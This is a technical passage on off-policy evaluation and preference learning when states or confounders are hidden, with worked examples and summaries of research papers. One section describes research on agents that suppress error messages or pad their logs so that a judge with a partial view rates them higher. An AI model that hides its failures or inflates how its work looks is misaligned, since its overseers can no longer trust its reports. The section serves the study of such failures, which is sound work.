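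Preference learning has the same error even though the log-ratio score never uses $\mu$. The log contains short runs with a return of 10 and long runs with a return of 9, so a judge who compares returns prefers the short ones 73% of the time. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, direct fitting makes the robot take the short way 73% of the time, but a robot that can't see the floor should take it only 27% of the time. A two-stage learner also goes wrong, because it infers that the short way never fails, always takes it, and earns 8 on average instead of 9. Adding a margin for luck would not help, because every short run in the log was lucky and a critic trained on the log would estimate the lucky return as the expected one.

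Many real logs omit a cause that affects both the action and the outcome. Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, describe a physician who tends to prescribe a drug to wealthier patients, who can afford it and would do better on any drug. If the log does not record wealth, the drug looks more effective than it is. They also describe alert drivers, who drive faster and have fewer accidents than tired ones, so a program that learns from traffic cameras may learn to treat speed as safe. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) adds that hidden causes are generally present in healthcare and operations, where experiments are too costly or unethical and people most need to learn from logs.

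A company can also create the problem by omitting from its logs something the agent saw, such as the account details on a human support agent's screen or a document that a language agent read.

Hidden causes also arise when the logs come from a privileged teacher. Engineers often train a robot in simulation by having a student with ordinary sensors imitate a teacher that sees the full state. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with an example in which a hidden state determines which of two doors is correct. Each door is equally likely to be correct. The reward is 2 for correctly opening the left door, 1 for correctly opening the right door, and 0 for opening the wrong one. The teacher always opens the correct door. A student that imitates the teacher without seeing the state opens each door half the time and gets an average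 reward of 0.75, although always choosing left would average 1. Reweighting the teacher's log gives estimates of 2 for "always left" and 1 for "always right", twice their true values, because the log contains only correct choices.

In another version, the student can take a penalty of 0.1 to find out which door is correct. The teacher already knows, so it never does this, and its log therefore contains no example of the student's most useful action. Li and colleagues train the teacher and the student together and keep the teacher close to what the student can imitate, but this requires new runs.

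### What else changes when the state is hidden

Even if the operator saw nothing that the log lacks, hidden states cause three other difficulties.

Transitions that are deterministic in the full state can be random given the history. In the earlier Safe and Risky example, suppose a hidden switch, set before each run, decides whether Risky yields 10 or 0. Nothing random happens after the start, but an agent that cannot see the switch faces the same gamble as before. The luck term returns, and multi-turn DPO again takes Risky 57% of the time instead of 27%. Comparing runs with the same switch setting doesn't help, since Safe yields 7 under both settings and the labels stay the same. Checking that replaying a run gives the same result therefore doesn't show that the loss is valid.

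Occupancy ratios also go wrong when a learner computes them from observations. Suppose a robot turns left or right at a junction and enters one of two identical-looking corridors. The right-hand corridor leads to the hall, with a reward of 1, and the left-hand one to a dead end. The logged robot went right 50% of the time, and the new policy goes right 90% of the time. Both policies always see the same corridor at the second step, so the estimated ratio there is 1. The forward calculation from the previous section then assigns the hall a ratio of 1 as well and values the new policy at 0.5 instead of 0.9. It assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant about the past, but the view of the corridor doesn't show which way the robot turned. The ratio for the whole record, which is the product of the action ratios at each step, is 1.8 for a right turn and gives the correct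 value, $0.5\times1.8=0.9$, but such products become very noisy in long runs.

A belief would avoid both the missing information and the growing history, but updating it requires $P$ and $O$. The learner therefore needs the unknown dynamics to summarise the history, even though they cancelled from the ratio. Suppose the parcel robot's learned model says that its sensor detects only 50% of wet floors instead of 90%. Without a damp reading, the robot puts the probability of a wet floor at 0.15 and the value of the short way at 8.5. It always takes the long way and loses the benefit of the sensor.

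### Assumptions that make evaluation possible

The simplest remedy is to assume sequential ignorability, which means that, given the recorded history, the logged action does not depend on anything hidden:

$$\mu(a_h\mid\ell_h,s_1,\dots,s_h)=\mu(a_h\mid\ell_h).$$

One can then estimate $\mu(a_h\mid\ell_h)$ from the log and weight the runs as usual. The assumption holds by design if a program chose the actions from logged inputs alone. For human operators, one cannot confirm it from the log. The operator who copies the hidden bit produces a log in which both choices are equally common and every run has return 1. An operator who tosses a coin in a world where both choices always give return 1 would produce the same log. "Always choose 1" has value 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no algorithm can determine its value from the log alone.

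Tennenholtz and colleagues show how large the error can be in a small POMDP with six hidden states. With one of its two parameters set to 0.5 and a discount factor close to 1, their formulas give a value of about 0.62 for the behaviour policy and 0.14 for the new one. Importance sampling with history-based probabilities estimates the new policy at 0.65, so it ranks the worse policy first. (The paper says this reversal happens when the parameter is above 0.8, but its own formulas put it below 0.8.)

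The log does not need to contain the hidden state if it contains the probabilities that the behaviour policy actually used. Suppose the operator copies the bit only 90% of the time. Weights based on the overall frequency of each choice give "always choose 1" an estimated value of 0.9. But if each run comes with the probability of the operator's choice given the bit, the weights are $1/0.9$ for the 45% of runs where the operator chose 1 and the bit was 1, and $1/0.1$ for the 5% where the operator chose 1 and the bit was 0. Only the first group earns a reward, so the estimate is $0.45/0.9=0.5$, which is correct. Li and colleagues use ratios of this kind to train the student, since they know the teacher's probabilities, but people rarely know their own.

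**Proxy variables.** A log may instead contain traces of the hidden cause. Suppose two sensors each report the bit correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the operator, who uses neither sensor, again copies the bit 90% of the time. The learner takes the runs in which the operator chose 1 and groups them by the second sensor's reading.

| Runs with choice 1 | Second sensor reads 0 | Second sensor reads 1 |
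|---|---|---|
| Share that pay 1 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Share in which the first sensor reads 1 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

It then solves for two numbers, $q(0)$ and $q(1)$, one for each reading of the first sensor, whose average matches the payment rate in both columns. The solution is $q(1)=4/3$ and $q(0)=-1/3$. The first sensor reads 1 half the time in the whole log, so the average of $q$ is $0.5\times4/3-0.5\times1/3=0.5$, which is the true value of "always choose 1".

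This works because the first sensor's reading depends on the bit and not on the operator's choice. The two columns contain different mixtures of zeros and ones, so a $q$ that fits both columns must average 1 when the bit is 1 and 0 when the bit is 0. If the operator copied the bit perfectly, every run with choice 1 would have the same bit, the columns would be identical, and many values of $q$ would fit.

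Tennenholtz and colleagues extend this idea to many steps, using consecutive observations as the two noisy views of the hidden state. Their method requires at least as many possible observations as hidden states, and the matrices of probabilities linking one observation to the next must be invertible. The matrices are not invertible if, for example, the hidden state is redrawn at random at every step, because the previous observation then contains no information about the current state. They also propose a model that separates observed from unobserved variables, which makes the matrices much smaller.

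The researchers tested the smaller version on a simulated doctor whose decisions depended partly on her mood and on how well the patient looked to her. Text notes could serve as proxies for both. In a typical environment, the proxy estimate stayed accurate at every level of confounding, while importance sampling became more biased as confounding increased and soon wrongly ranked the new policy above the doctor's. In an environment that the researchers had searched for, the proxy estimate became very noisy because its matrices were nearly impossible to invert. Each test used ten million runs of only four steps. *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) objects that the method relies on complex invertibility assumptions and works only for small, finite problems.

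**Future-dependent value functions.** The function $q$ stood in for a single payment. The same idea can stand in for the value of the rest of a run. Let $F_h$ be the record from step $h$ onwards, and look for functions $g_h$ whose average, given the hidden state, equals that state's value under $\pi$. If $\pi$ and $\mu$ both act on the current observation alone, these functions satisfy

$$\mathbb E_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi(a_h\mid x_h)}{\mu(a_h\mid x_h)}\big(r_h+g_{h+1}(F_{h+1})\big)-g_h(F_h)\,\Big|\,\text{record before step }h\Big]=0.$$

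This resembles the Bellman equation, with later observations replacing the state and earlier ones serving as the second sensor. Each equation contains one action ratio instead of a product of many, so the weights do not explode. But the later observations must contain enough information to express the value of each hidden state, and the earlier ones must distinguish between the hidden states. The learner also needs an estimated reward, as it did for weighting visits.

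**Bounds.** When none of these assumptions is credible, a learner can still find a range for a policy's value. In the original bit example, half the runs contain the choice 1 and have a reward of 1. The reward that choosing 1 would have produced in the other half is unknown but lies between 0 and 1, so the value of "always choose 1" is between 0.5 and 1. This range contains the true value but is too wide to be very useful.

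Assuming that the hidden influence is weak narrows the range at any one decision, but the uncertainty multiplies over a run. Suppose each logged action seems to have had a probability of 0.5, but the true probability could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55. After 20 decisions, the correct weight could be anywhere from 0.15 to 8.2 times the calculated one. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) also find that a little confounding at every decision can heavily bias estimates. They therefore develop bounds for cases in which a hidden cause affects mainly one decision, and show in simulations of sepsis and autism treatment that the bounds can separate reliable conclusions from fragile ones.

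### Learning a reward from estimated beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci study a model-based learner that has preference labels for histories. The learner first estimates $P$ and $O$ from logged observations and actions. It then applies Bayes' rule along each labelled history to get a belief at each step, and computes the expected reward features of each action under that belief. Finally, it fits a Bradley-Terry model to the difference in total features between the two histories in each labelled pair.

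An error in the learned model enters the belief again at every step, and Bayes' rule can amplify errors from earlier steps. To rule out unlimited growth, Zolnouri and Cayci measure two kinds of overlap. The coefficient $\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. Both are 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. If

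$$c=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1,$$

the expected error in the belief never exceeds $1/(1-c)$ times the error that the model adds at one step. In one of their examples, $\kappa_P=0.71$ and $\kappa_\Phi=0.32$, so $c\approx0.88$ and errors can grow by a factor of about 8.

The condition requires the influence of past states to fade quickly. It always holds if $\kappa_P$ is above 0.75, but if two states lead to completely different next states, $\kappa_P=0$ and $c$ is at least 1. This rules out hidden facts that never change, such as a patient's genotype or a user's lasting preferences. It also rules out most deterministic environments, the kind that suits multi-turn DPO. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition is conservative for nearly deterministic systems. It is sufficient for stable beliefs but not necessary, so a filter may still work well when the condition fails.

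Their bound on the reward error has three terms. The first is sampling error, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of labels. The second comes from wrong beliefs, and the third from regularisation, a small bias that keeps the calculation stable. With their choice of regularisation, the last two terms together shrink in proportion to the square root of the average belief error, and extra labels do not directly reduce them. A team with a poor model of the hidden state should therefore improve that model before collecting more labels.

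Zolnouri and Cayci tested the steps separately, all on synthetic data:

- **Beliefs.** With 20 hidden states and a deliberately perturbed model, the belief error rose at first and then levelled off. It was larger when $c$ was larger and grew roughly in proportion to the perturbation.
- **The model.** From 80,000 runs of 200 steps, the estimation procedure reduced the median error in the model to 42% of its starting value after 20 rounds. The researchers had selected the test models for good behaviour and started the search near the truth.
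- **The reward.** More labels, up to 50,000, reduced the error in the reward, and larger belief errors generally increased it. The researchers added the belief errors by hand, without running a filter.

The experiments agree with the theory, but none runs the whole procedure from a log to a policy. The labels come from an ideal judge, who compares expected rewards under the correct beliefs. A clinician who knows how the patient fared would instead be judging luck in part. The method also does not remove confounding, because the model-fitting step treats the logged actions as given. If the operator chose the short way only on dry floors, the fitted model would still not reflect the danger of taking it on wet ones.

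### When the judge sees only part of the run

The policy and the log may both be complete while the judge sees very little. Someone who rates a software assistant may read its summary but not the thousands of lines of output behind it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a judge who sees only observations, forms a belief $B(\tau\mid\ell)$ about what really happened, and compares expected returns under that belief. When each trajectory $\tau$ always produces the same observations $\ell(\tau)$, a learner that ignores all this infers the return

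$$R_{\text{obs}}(\tau)=\sum_{\tau'}B(\tau'\mid\ell(\tau))\,R(\tau').$$

With unlimited labels, the learner recovers how good each run looks to the judge, up to a constant, and then searches for the policy whose runs look best. Lang and colleagues extend the argument to DPO, because a directly fitted policy also implies a reward that matches the judge's preferences as well as possible.

The main example is an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time and is then worth 5. A failure is worth −4 if the error is visible and −5 if it is suppressed, because a suppressed failure is harder to repair. Not trying is worth 0 and leaves the same empty log as a suppressed failure. Installing normally is worth 0.5 on average, and installing with errors suppressed is worth 0. But if the judge thinks that an empty log conceals a failure with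 probability $q$, suppressing errors appears to be worth $2.5-2.5q$, which is more than installing normally when $q$ is below 0.8.

Lang and colleagues prove that if a policy looks optimal to the judge but isn't, it must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly optimal policy. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better to the judge, and the judge overestimates its runs by more on average. In overjustification, the policy reduces how much the judge underestimates its runs but lowers the real return. For example, an agent may fill the log with detail that the user doesn't want, because a sceptical judge would otherwise assume it had done nothing. The agent doesn't have to intend either fault.

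A fixed dataset makes this harder to notice. If the behaviour policy rarely suppressed errors, the judge would be right to label runs with an empty error log as harmless. Those labels stop being reasonable once the new policy suppresses errors in every run. Pessimism gives little protection if the dataset contains enough runs with suppressed errors, because their labels are consistent and nothing in the data shows that they are wrong.

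### When labels cannot reveal the return

A learner could correct for the judge's limited view if it knew the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues work out what the learner could then infer from the labels. Changing the true return by an amount $D(\tau)$ for each trajectory leaves the labels the same if the average of $D$ under the judge's belief is zero for every record the judge might see. The learner can rule out any $D$ that does not come from a change in per-state rewards. The remaining choices of $D$ make up the ambiguity. The labels determine the return, up to a constant, exactly when the only remaining choice is zero for every trajectory.

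In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the judge believes the agent did so in 10% of such cases, the labels determine only a weighted average, 0.9 times the value of an ordinary success plus 0.1 times the value of a success with errors suppressed. If that average is 5, the two values could both be 5, but they could also be 0 and 50, and an agent trained on the second pair would always suppress errors. If the same two outcomes also occurred on another kind of machine, where the judge thought each equally likely, the labels would determine a second average. If that were also 5, both values would have to be 5. Labels from situations in which the judge holds different beliefs can therefore identify values that more labels from the first machine would leave ambiguous.

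Lang and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated judge in four versions of their examples. The ordinary method learned a suboptimal policy in all four, and the corrected one found the optimal policy in three. The return was ambiguous in the fourth and also in one of the three successes, and they attribute that success to luck. They prove that small mistakes about the judge's beliefs do little harm when the return is unambiguous. But real judges' beliefs differ and are hard to write down, and few people form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) continues this work with a more general theory of belief models and a proposal for using them in practice.

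The hidden variable can also be the judge's internal state, such as mood or confidence. In *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024) let the reward depend on this state, which changes as the judge reads and which the learner never sees. They prove that replacing the state with its distribution given the history leaves a policy's expected return unchanged. The reward then depends on the whole history, so the best policy may have to remember earlier parts of the conversation.

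Ignoring a hidden cause distorts estimates from preference labels more than estimates of expected return, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Suppose one answer is better than another by 4 when the reader is in a good mood and worse by 2 when the reader is in a bad mood, and both moods are equally common. The average difference is 1, which would correspond to the reader preferring the first answer in 73% of comparisons. The reader actually prefers it in only 55%, so a learner that ignores mood infers a difference of 0.2.

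### What a log must contain

Anyone who wants to use trajectory ratios later should decide what to record before the runs take place.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Everything the behaviour policy could see, including text that the interface later cuts or hides | Hidden causes make some actions look better than they are |
| The probability of each action when it was chosen, and which policy or person chose it | The learner has to estimate $\mu$, possibly from incomplete histories |
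| Observations and actions in order, with tool output marked | The learner cannot reconstruct the history or separate choices from responses |
| Exactly what the judge saw, and when | A good impression counts as a good result |

For a language agent, the first row includes the system instructions, retrieved documents and any notes carried over from earlier sessions, so copying the visible conversation is not enough. Software can easily store the probabilities, but people usually cannot, so logs of human decisions need another safeguard.

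The most convincing test for a hidden cause is to randomize a small share of the decisions, where this is safe, and mark them in the log. Suppose a coin flip replaces the operator's choice in 100 of 1,000 runs of the hidden-bit game. The coin will choose 1 in about 50 of those runs, and only about 25 of these will earn the reward, whereas every run in which the operator chose 1 earns it. This difference shows that a hidden cause exists, even if no one knows what it is.
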